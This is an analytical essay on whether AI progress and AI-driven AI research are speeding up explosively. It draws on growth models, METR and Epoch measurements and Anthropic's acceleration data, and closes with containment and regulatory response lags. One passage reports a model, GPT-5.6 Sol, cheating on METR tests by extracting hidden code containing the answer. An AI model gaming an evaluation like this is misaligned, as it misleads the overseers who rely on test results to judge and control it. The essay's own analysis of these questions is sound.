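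If AI improves only in efficiency, it finishes its own tasks faster and faster but then has to wait for people to finish theirs. Improving only its capability spreads a fixed amount of computing power over more and more tasks.

Each condition requires a score above 1. Tadepalli calculates the efficiency score by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff (0.92/0.86), which gives 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. The capability score is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. It depends on how quickly AI has learned to complete longer tasks, and on the assumption that research tasks have the same spread of lengths as the tasks in METR's tests. Under that assumption, each doubling of the length of task that AI can complete automates about 60% of the work still left to people.

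Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. This figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover the published estimates and left out the computing power that experiments need. More usefully, efficiency was the weaker side in 80% of the draws.

### A bottleneck in numbers

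Tadepalli's model makes it possible to calculate how much a few human tasks can hold back research. Let a be the share of tasks that AI can do, and X the amount of work AI can supply, with the human research staff counted as 1. If doing more of one task makes up only partly for doing less of another, with an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.5, total research effort is

R = 1/(a²/X + (1 − a)²)

The table shows research effort relative to a team without AI.

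| Work AI can supply | Half of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 93 | 926 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 99 | 5,050 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

When AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited computing power raises research effort only fourfold. When it can do 90%, the first hundred units of AI labour raise research effort greatly, but going from 1,000 units to 10,000 adds only 7%. If automation stopped at 90%, research effort would level off at 100 times its original amount. Technology would grow much faster at first, but with research effort fixed and β above 0, its growth rate would then fall.

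The ceiling depends on how well tasks can replace one another. If σ were 0, so that every task had to keep pace with the rest, 90% automation would raise research effort at most tenfold. If σ were 0.61, Tadepalli's preferred value, the ceiling would be about 370 times. A bottleneck doesn't rule out acceleration, but automation has to keep reducing the share of work that needs people.

### Why past automation suggests a slower change

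Jones and Tonetti expect these human tasks to slow growth for decades. In their model, people and machines perform many tasks to produce goods and ideas, and companies automate more of these tasks over time. The tasks left to people become "weak links". As automated work becomes cheaper, a rising share of spending goes to human work, where productivity improves slowly.

One projection bases the speed of future automation on its past effects in American industries. Growth accelerates for about 75 years, but output is only about 4% higher by 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and about 19% higher by 2060. The 2040 figure amounts to roughly 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. This growth is explosive in the sense that its rate keeps rising, but the rate stays far below the 30% threshold.

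This is the best economic argument against a sudden change, because it explains how earlier machines improved so quickly while the economy grew at about 2% a year. Its weak point is that it assumes AI will spread through tasks about as fast as past automation did. Looms and spreadsheets each replaced particular kinds of work, whereas a general system might learn many tasks within a few years.

The optimistic models rely on narrower evidence. Tadepalli's capability estimate is based on 96 measured tasks, mostly in software, where AI has improved especially fast. Jones and Tonetti's evidence is older but covers much more of the economy. Software research could therefore accelerate roughly as Tadepalli's model allows while total output follows a path closer to Jones and Tonetti's.

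More AI-assisted research may also mean more duplication. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study of scientific papers in which researchers who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics shrank by about 5%. Adopters may have been more productive to begin with. But if AI systems trained on the same material pursue similar ideas, λ will be lower, and adding automated researchers will speed up progress less than their number suggests.

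### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his model, the outcome depends on whether computers and software can easily replace other inputs. If they can, companies spend a growing share of their money on computing as it becomes cheaper, and the economy's growth rate moves closer to that of computing. If they can't, computing's share of spending shrinks, however fast it improves.

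Nordhaus derived several tests from this model. For instance, productivity and wages should grow faster before a singularity, and capital's share of income should rise. Most of the tests failed. The two exceptions were that capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital had both risen, but so slowly that a singularity would still be many decades away.

These results are good evidence that computers had not started an economic explosion by the 2010s. They are less informative about automated research, because Nordhaus's data predate AI systems that could do much research. National statistics would also not show an acceleration inside a few companies until the resulting products were widely used.

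### Thorstad's critique

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad questions the claim that self-improving AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than people. He argues that such a strong claim needs equally strong evidence, and that its best-known defenders, the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, don't provide it.

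Some of Thorstad's reasons are familiar from economics: ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical resources run out. He adds that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess and weather forecasting. If intelligence behaves similarly, a hundredfold increase in computing power might improve it only modestly.

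The last argument depends partly on the choice of scale, because chess ratings are logarithmic. Ord shows that taking a logarithm can make explosive growth look slower but cannot remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity.

Thorstad is right that the ability to self-improve does not guarantee acceleration, and Chan and colleagues' estimates are too uncertain to provide the strong evidence he asks for. But his conclusion is about a very large and long-lasting rise in intelligence. A tenfold acceleration that ended after two years would not meet his definition, yet it could still produce many years' worth of ordinary progress.

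### Experiments, time and physical limits

Automated researchers still need computers for their experiments. About 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to work other than the final training of its models, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, though it could if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. The one attempt to measure how easily extra researchers can replace computing power was inconclusive.

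Growth is also limited by how long each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Ord shows that growth can reach a singularity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Suppose each generation of computers doubles the speed of the automated researchers who design the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, their speed reaches infinity after four years. But if no generation can take less than three months, growth eventually becomes exponential, with speed doubling every three months.

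Large training runs now take three months or more. Near the end of the 17-month example, software efficiency doubles about every two weeks. If each improvement needed a three-month training run, every run would have to make software about 60 times as efficient to keep that pace. Developers can improve an existing model in other ways, and more efficient training could shorten the runs, but it is unclear how much either would help.

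Ord therefore thinks an explosion might pass through three phases. Growth would speed up as machines took over research, become exponential again once the generation time could no longer fall, and finally slow as the technology reached its limits. Some limits could be close. For example, if a piece of code uses half of a chip's maximum speed, better programming can at most double its performance. Other limits could be very far away, so although an explosion must end, a lot could change first.

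### What decides the matter

The next table shows the main quantities that determine whether AI research accelerates.

| Quantity | Needed for acceleration | Current estimate |
|---|---|---|
| λ/β in AI research, with fixed computing power | above 1 | about 0.8 to 1.9, depending on the field |
| Tadepalli's efficiency score | above 1 | 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52) |
| Tadepalli's capability score | above 1 | 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22) |
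| Extra research effort per point on Epoch's index | about 15% | 9% or less |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) | no single value, but a higher one helps | 0.61 (range 0 to 0.83) |
| Shortest possible generation time | no single value, but a shorter one helps | unknown |

Efficiency is the most important of these to measure better. Tadepalli finds that knowing its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Cunningham and colleagues consider the link from algorithms to capability the best measured part of their model, but they have almost no direct evidence on how much a more capable AI adds to research effort.

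AI companies could supply much of the missing data. They know how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and automated research, but they publish few of the figures. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether research effort is rising because AI has improved or because companies are spending more.

Even with better data from AI companies, the effect on the whole economy would remain uncertain, because it depends on how quickly other industries can use the technology. In a 2026 survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

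## Is AI progress up to 2026 exponential or faster?

AI has probably been improving exponentially, at a rate that rose sharply in 2024. Data from Anthropic suggest a second rise since October 2025, but they are too recent and uncertain to show that growth has become explosive.

In explosive growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking, for instance from eight months to four, then to three, then to two. A single drop from eight months to four may only mean that the quantity has moved to a faster exponential. Telling these apart takes at least three successive periods, each long enough to give a reliable doubling time.

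### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. The researchers timed experts on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so the researchers could estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes an expert an hour.

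In January 2026, METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, published new estimates of how fast the horizon was growing.

| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days |
| 2023–2025 | 131 days |
| 2024–2025 | 89 days |

Because the periods overlap, a single change in the growth rate could explain why the doubling time seems to keep shrinking. If the horizon had doubled every 200 days until the end of 2023 and every 89 days after that, the average doubling time would be 147 days for 2019–2025, 109 days for 2023–2025 and 89 days for 2024–2025.

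Periods that don't overlap give a fairer test. The next table uses METR's estimates for four leading models.

| From | To | Growth in horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 3.5 to 60 minutes | 174 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 60 to 214 minutes | 89 days |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 214 to 320 minutes | 188 days |

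The doubling time halves and then doubles again, but the increase isn't good evidence of a slowdown. The individual estimates are too noisy to show whether the doubling time is still shrinking. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

The measured growth rate also depends on which tasks METR uses. When METR revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The revision lowered GPT-4's estimated time horizon by 35% to 57%, depending on the version, and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

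METR considers measured time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. Once a model completes nearly every task, METR can tell that the model's horizon is long but can't measure it.

Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's horizon depended heavily on how the testers treated its attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

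*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the results useful.

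### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Few models have taken all the same tests, so Epoch estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together. It arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. A later Epoch AI analysis dated the change to September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The 13 reasoning models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026 all lie within about two points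 of a straight line. If growth had kept accelerating, the latest models should have scored above that line.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more formally by fitting eight curves, including a hyperbola, to four measures of AI capability. For each measure, it fitted the curves to the models released up to a certain date, used the fitted curves to predict the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process.

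Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on three measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. This suggests that progress sped up once rather than continuously, but the evidence is weak because several curves that keep accelerating predicted the results nearly as well.

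The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It is based on WeirdML, a set of programming problems in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies have not focused their training on this kind of problem. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so models can learn by trial and error. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

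### How the scale changes the shape

A straight line on Epoch's index and an exponential rise in METR's time horizon can describe the same progress, because a steady rise on the index is equivalent to exponential growth in the computing power used for training. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by 6.5 points whenever this computing power grows by a factor of about 2.7. Without better algorithms, developers would need about 8.6 times as much of it each year to gain 14 points a year, which means doubling it roughly every four months.

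The time horizon could also look explosive if AI improves at a steady pace. If a two-year project is mostly a series of month-long tasks, a model that can handle a month of work may need little extra ability to handle two years, so its horizon would suddenly rise sharply. If long projects instead require a kind of judgement that short tasks don't, the horizon could stall while models keep getting better.

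A shrinking doubling time on one scale is therefore weak evidence of explosive growth. The speed-up in 2024 is more convincing because it appears on several scales at about the same time.

### Growth in money, chips and staff

AI can improve exponentially without any feedback if companies keep adding resources exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast these resources have grown.

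| Resource | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train notable models, since 2010 | 4 to 5 times | 5 to 6 months |
| Total capacity of the world's AI chips | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2 to 3 times | 8 to 12 months |

These estimates are average growth rates, and they provide no evidence that the doubling times are shrinking. But companies have published little about their training runs since 2024, so a recent change could be hard to detect.

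Training compute also can't keep growing at this pace indefinitely. If the computing power used for the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year while the world's total capacity grows 3.3-fold, each run's share of that capacity would rise nearly fivefold in five years. Money could run short too, since AI companies still fund much of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. Another obstacle is local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

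Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up even with a fixed number of researchers and chips. Nobody has been able to observe this directly, because both have kept growing. Researchers instead have to estimate how much of the progress comes from AI itself.

### How much AI speeds up its own development

Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its AI research that Claude leads with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that the share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for caution.

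The index also can't show explosive growth by itself, because a share can't exceed 100%. In those five months, the share of work that people still led fell only from 99% to 74%. If every research task had to keep pace with the others, fully automating 26% of them would speed up research by at most about 35%.

A more direct measure is how fast Anthropic's models improve. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic's published estimates were still below the threshold in early autumn. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they rose from at least 1.5 times the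 earlier pace in September to about 1.7 times in a later document. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study so far. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own version of the Epoch index, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports.

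METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considers that figure very uncertain. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting researchers rather than working alone. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold.

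If progress sped up in 2024 and again in late 2025, AI would be much closer to meeting the test for explosive growth, but the second speed-up is much less certain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

Part of Anthropic's acceleration may have been catch-up. The next table shows the yearly gain in Epoch's index over two periods, calculated from the scores of publicly released models.

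| Best available model | February 2024 to September 2025 | September 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9 points | 22.4 points |
| Any company | 14.8 points | 18.0 points |

Anthropic's pace rose by about 70%, but the pace for all companies rose by only about 20%. Anthropic was about three points behind OpenAI at the end of September 2025 and had taken the lead by June 2026. Even the 20% increase could be noise, because a three-point error, which is common for these scores, changes a yearly rate measured over nine months by about four points.

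The unreleased models strengthen the case for a second rise, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later increase.

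### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

In September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each extra point on Epoch's index raises research effort by at most 9%, less than the 15% needed for a self-sustaining acceleration.

In more recent informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If productivity really doubled, and research effort with it, the latest improvement would meet the 15% condition as long as the new model was no more than about five points better.

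But METR considers these polls very weak evidence. Employees answered them with little effort, and a person who finishes their own work faster may still have to wait for experiments or colleagues. Such polls reveal little about a whole company, since a 12-fold gain in reported productivity went with a roughly twofold gain in the speed of progress.

OpenAI's figures show less acceleration. A report by the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), puts progress on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly above Epoch's 14.

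The same report shows why feedback is hard to separate from higher spending. OpenAI's typical researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. Better models give researchers a reason to use more AI, but OpenAI also has to provide the chips to run it. If research speeds up because a company moves more of its chips to this work, part of the gain will end when it has no more chips to move.

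### Tests and real research

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam says he thinks forecasts of an imminent explosion rely too much on tests. He compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied.

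METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and that AI does worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it.

OpenAI's figures support Naam's view of how capable AI is in practice. According to iXBT, the company's AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On four- to eight-hour tasks, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Extrapolating to shorter tasks suggests that agents succeeded half the time on tasks of a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours by the autumn. METR's tests had already put Claude Opus 4.5 at more than five hours a year earlier.

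By this rough calculation, task length doubled every five or six months, slower than METR's recent trend but still fast exponential growth. Two dates are too few to tell whether the doubling time is shrinking, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to AI. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

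Laboratory leaders are more inclined to expect acceleration. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry, and called for companies to slow down. His co-founder Jack Clark had earlier estimated a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, was more cautious about the present, saying that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that it was hard to say by how much (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

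These leaders can see data that outsiders can't, but they have a commercial interest in convincing investors that their models are improving quickly. Researchers at OpenAI told the company that the main ideas behind its latest models still came mostly from people.

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. The next year of data should help test whether it does compound. Anthropic's models should keep improving at about twice their old pace if AI assistance has brought a one-time gain, but if the gain compounds, that pace should double again in less time than the first doubling took.

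## What does the shape of the growth curve change for containment?

If a society always takes the same time to respond to a dangerous technology, the shape of the growth curve helps determine whether it can keep up. Under exponential growth, the technology advances by the same factor during every delay, so lawmakers can allow for it, whereas under explosive growth that factor keeps rising. Even exponential growth can be too fast for a slow response.

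### Suleyman's argument

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, made a widely read case for containment in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar. They start from the historical pattern that nearly every important technology became cheaper and easier to use, and then spread widely. They expect AI and synthetic biology, the design of new organisms, to do the same.

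They argue that these technologies will be harder to contain than earlier ones because a few people can use them to do enormous harm, and because they improve very quickly, have many uses, and can increasingly operate without human direction. Companies also expect large profits from them, and governments fear falling behind their rivals.

Containment therefore looks impossible to Suleyman and Bhaskar, but they argue that society must achieve it anyway because the alternatives are worse. If the technologies spread freely, someone might use a cheap DNA synthesiser to start a pandemic. If governments try to prevent this by watching everyone, they may become authoritarian. And a society that gives up new technology may lose the ability to solve its other problems. These dangers are a good reason to look for a method of containment, but they aren't evidence that one exists.

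Suleyman does not want to stop AI altogether. Suleyman (2024), in *Containment for AI*, describes containment as a combination of laws, treaties, technical safety measures and public pressure that keeps the technology under control. The book proposes ten steps:

- fund far more research on safety
- audit AI systems to check that safety measures work
- slow development, for instance with export controls
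- get critics to help build the technology
- make companies pursue more than profit
- have governments build technology and employ experts themselves
- negotiate international treaties
- persuade researchers to take containment seriously
- build public movements for it
- make all of these measures work together

Slowing development is the only containment measure that acts directly on the growth curve. Audits and government expertise could shorten the response lag, the time between the first sign of danger and a working limit. Treaties could keep a slowdown in one country from giving another the lead.

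### Which kind of growth Suleyman describes

Suleyman calls the growth of AI exponential, but parts of his argument depend on explosive growth. *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (Suleyman, 2026) reports that the computing used to train the largest AI models rose from 10^14 operations in 2010 to more than 10^26 in 2025, doubling about every 4.5 months. He expects "effective compute", which also accounts for better algorithms, to grow another thousandfold by the end of 2028, doubling about every 3.3 months.

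The two figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show an acceleration. Suleyman also says that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months. Combined with the past growth in computing, this means that effective compute doubled about every 2.9 months. The growth he forecasts, which he calls an explosion, is therefore slightly slower than the past growth his own figures imply.

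Suleyman's historical examples don't show acceleration either. He says Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and about 1,000 fifty years later, so the number doubled every five years. Carl Benz had sold 69 cars by 1893, and the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines a little over a century later. If those 69 cars are counted as all the engines of the time, the number doubled every four to five years. The comparison is rough, but the two inventions, four centuries apart, appear to have spread at about the same pace.

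Elsewhere, Suleyman writes that centuries or even millennia of technological change now happen within years or months. A constant growth rate can't compress change in this way. But Suleyman and Bhaskar describe a mechanism that could, in which progress in any one of AI, genetics and robotics speeds up progress in the others. Davidson and colleagues model this feedback between fields, while Suleyman and Bhaskar assert it in their opening chapter without measuring it.

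### Objections to the plan

Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, writing in *AI’s Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), find Suleyman's warning more convincing than his remedies. They particularly object to his call for an "Apollo program" on safety. Landing on the moon was a hard engineering problem with a clear goal and one government in charge, whereas containing AI would require countries and companies with conflicting interests to agree on what they want. Mitcham and Fuchs doubt that any nation or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development everywhere. Suleyman himself admits that no organised "we" exists to carry out his plan, and proposes to build one.

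Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), in a review also titled *The Coming Wave*, agree with Suleyman about the problem but think he relies too much on the nation-state. If people anywhere can use an American or Chinese advance, no country can contain it alone, and countries would have to give up some sovereignty to act together. This objection is stronger if growth is explosive, because countries usually take longer to negotiate an agreement than to pass their own laws.

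Worley (2024), in another review of *The Coming Wave*, thinks that Suleyman overstates the threat and neglects gradual adaptation. He calls most of the ten steps "grandiose and largely unattainable". Gradual adaptation works well if growth is linear, and perhaps if it is slowly exponential, but it would work much less well if each new generation of technology arrived sooner than the last. Worley's objection therefore depends partly on which curve technology follows.

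Foreign Policy In Focus' *AI Techno Determinism and Techno Pessimism* criticises Suleyman for treating AI development as driven by technology itself and for paying too little attention to capitalism. If investment sets much of the pace of growth, then taxes, subsidies and liability rules can change that pace, and the spread of technology is less of a natural law than Suleyman suggests.

Suleyman's position has become harder to reconcile with his warnings. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), he writes that people would have to contain a self-improving AI constantly rather than once, and that nobody he has met has a reassuring plan for this. He proposes more specialised systems with less autonomy, which he thinks would be easier to control. But he runs a company that builds AI, and five months later he told readers that AI's rapid growth would certainly continue.

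### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

The British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is hard to control a technology at the right time. When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it and millions of people depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. He pointed out that in the early days of the car, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from the roads.

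Inventors often can't predict how people will use their inventions either. Suleyman gives the example of Thomas Edison, who meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified when most buyers wanted to play music. The manufacturers who put chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators didn't know the chemicals would damage the ozone layer.

Collingridge recommended keeping technologies flexible so that people could correct mistakes after discovering them. He did not think better forecasts would solve the problem. For example, a city that keeps its railways while cars spread can still shift away from cars later. This advice works only if people have enough time between discovering the harm and losing the ability to correct it.

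Lawyers call a related difficulty the "pacing problem": technology changes faster than the law. In 2009 the writer Larry Downes proposed the rule that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. The legal scholar Gary Marchant added in 2011 that many laws assume that technology won't change, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower.

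General laws reduce the pacing problem. A ban on fraud applies to fraud by telephone, email or chatbot without a new statute, so its response lag can be close to zero. The problem is much worse when a technology creates a kind of harm that existing laws don't cover, or when an agency must write detailed technical standards before it can enforce anything.

### What happens during a five-year response lag

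The figures below use the growth equation to illustrate how much the shape of the curve matters. They are not published forecasts. Suppose a technology's capability initially grows at a rate that would double it every two years, and lawmakers always need five years to turn a warning into a working limit.

If g is the growth rate when the warning comes and L is the response lag, an exponential technology grows by a factor of e^(gL) before the limit takes effect. On a hyperbola the factor is

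(1 − B·g·L)^(−1/B)

The table shows this factor for warnings in different years. All three curves start with the same growth rate, and B is 0.1 for the hyperbola.

| Year of the warning | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 11 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 22 |
| 15 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 88 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 5.7 | 4,100 |

Under exponential growth, lawmakers can plan for the delay. If they know the level at which a technology becomes dangerous, they always have to start work at about a sixth of that level. Under linear growth, they can start at a growing fraction of the dangerous level. On the hyperbola, they would have to start at a seventh of the dangerous level in the first year but at less than a four-thousandth of it in year 20, when they might not recognise the danger.

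If the warning came in year 25, no margin would be large enough, because the hyperbola reaches infinity in year 29, before the five years are over. A real technology would stop following the curve before then, so the figure of 4,100 only illustrates how badly a fixed delay can fail. The same B of 0.1 had almost no visible effect over a century in the worked example that began with 2% growth. Its effect is so large here because the technology starts out growing about 17 times as fast.

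To keep growth during the lag at 5.7-fold on this hyperbola, lawmakers would have to act within about 16% of the time left before the singularity. That is 4.6 years at the start but 17 months in year 20. Institutions therefore have to keep getting faster if growth is explosive, whereas under exponential growth a lag that is short enough can stay the same length.

But even exponential growth at a constant rate can be too fast for lawmakers. A technology that doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace of METR's time horizon, would grow about 33,000-fold in five years, which is more than the hyperbola grows in the five years after year 20. To limit growth during the lag to 5.7-fold, lawmakers would have to respond within ten months. Growth during the lag also increases if the lag lengthens. If Marchant is right that legal institutions are slowing down, and the lag rises from five years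 to six, a technology that doubles every two years would grow eightfold before lawmakers respond, rather than 5.7-fold.

The calculation also assumes that proportional growth is what matters, but for pollution the total amount often matters more. Exponential growth adds about 1,000 times as much during the fifth five-year lag as during the first, so the harm can outgrow a government's ability to repair it even if the doubling time stays constant.

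### How much time a slowdown buys

In this simple model, a slowdown early in an explosive process causes the same delay as one in an exponential process, because the delay doesn't compound. If everyone halves the speed of development for a year, the technology makes six months' progress in twelve months, then continues along the same curve and reaches every later level six months late.

The result holds for linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth because the model makes the speed of growth depend only on the technology's current level. Under hyperbolic growth, the singularity also comes exactly six months later. The delay is the same length whenever the slowdown happens, but the timing affects which systems people have extra time to study.

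The two curves differ in how much growth happens in six months. If the slowdown happens during the first twenty years, an exponential technology would be about 16% less capable in year 20 than it would otherwise have been, and the hyperbolic one about 42% less capable. Someone who needs six more months to finish a safety test gains equally in both cases, but someone who wants to limit what the technology can do by a particular date gains more if growth is explosive. They also give up more of the technology's benefits.

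A slowdown delays technology less if rivals do not join it. Suppose the leading company halves its speed for a year while a competitor three months behind continues at full speed. The competitor catches up after six months. At the end of the year, the best available technology is only three months behind where it would have been, and the cautious company is three months behind its competitor. In year 20 of the example, three months' progress adds about 9% to capability on the exponential and about a third on the hyperbola. A company that slows down alone therefore falls further behind in capability if growth is explosive.

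The delay can also shrink after the slowdown ends. If a company pauses training but keeps buying chips, it can restart with more computing power and recover some of the lost time. In Jones's model of steady growth, a delay eventually disappears because the number of researchers keeps rising. If λ is 1 and that number grows by 4.5% a year, about half of the delay would be gone after 15 years.

A delay can also last longer than expected, because experienced researchers might leave for other work or investors might lose interest. In Roodman's model, people can forget useful knowledge, and a long enough slowdown in one field could have a similar effect.

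### Which rules still work when growth speeds up

Governments have mostly relied on fixed thresholds to regulate AI. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in 2025. At the average pace implied by Suleyman's figures, the largest training runs grow from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in 15 months.

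Better algorithms weaken such a threshold even if nobody uses more computing. If the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, then after four years a developer can stay below the threshold and match a model that would originally have needed 64 times as much computing. Under exponential progress, the threshold weakens 64-fold every four years. If each halving instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the first 64-fold weakening takes about 37 months, the second 20, and the third 11.

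Lawmakers could instead lower the threshold on a schedule. A schedule that assumes a two-year doubling time works well if growth is exponential. If growth follows the hyperbola from the earlier example, the schedule is wrong by 19% after five years, by a factor of more than two after ten years, and by a factor of about 130 after twenty. If growth is linear, the schedule becomes so strict that it catches harmless products.

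An agency can avoid this by tying the threshold to measured capability instead of the date, as long as it can measure capability quickly. METR already has trouble measuring the most capable AI systems, so a rule based on such measurements would fail when it mattered most.

Lawmakers can also set a limit before the technology gains a dangerous capability. For instance, a law could require secure storage for any AI system that can help a novice make a biological weapon, even if no such system exists yet. Most of the response lag would then pass before the danger appears, whatever the shape of the curve. The drawback, as Collingridge described, is that lawmakers would have to act before they know what harm the technology will do. For example, if they had followed the royal commission's advice when regulating the car, they would have written strict rules about dust.

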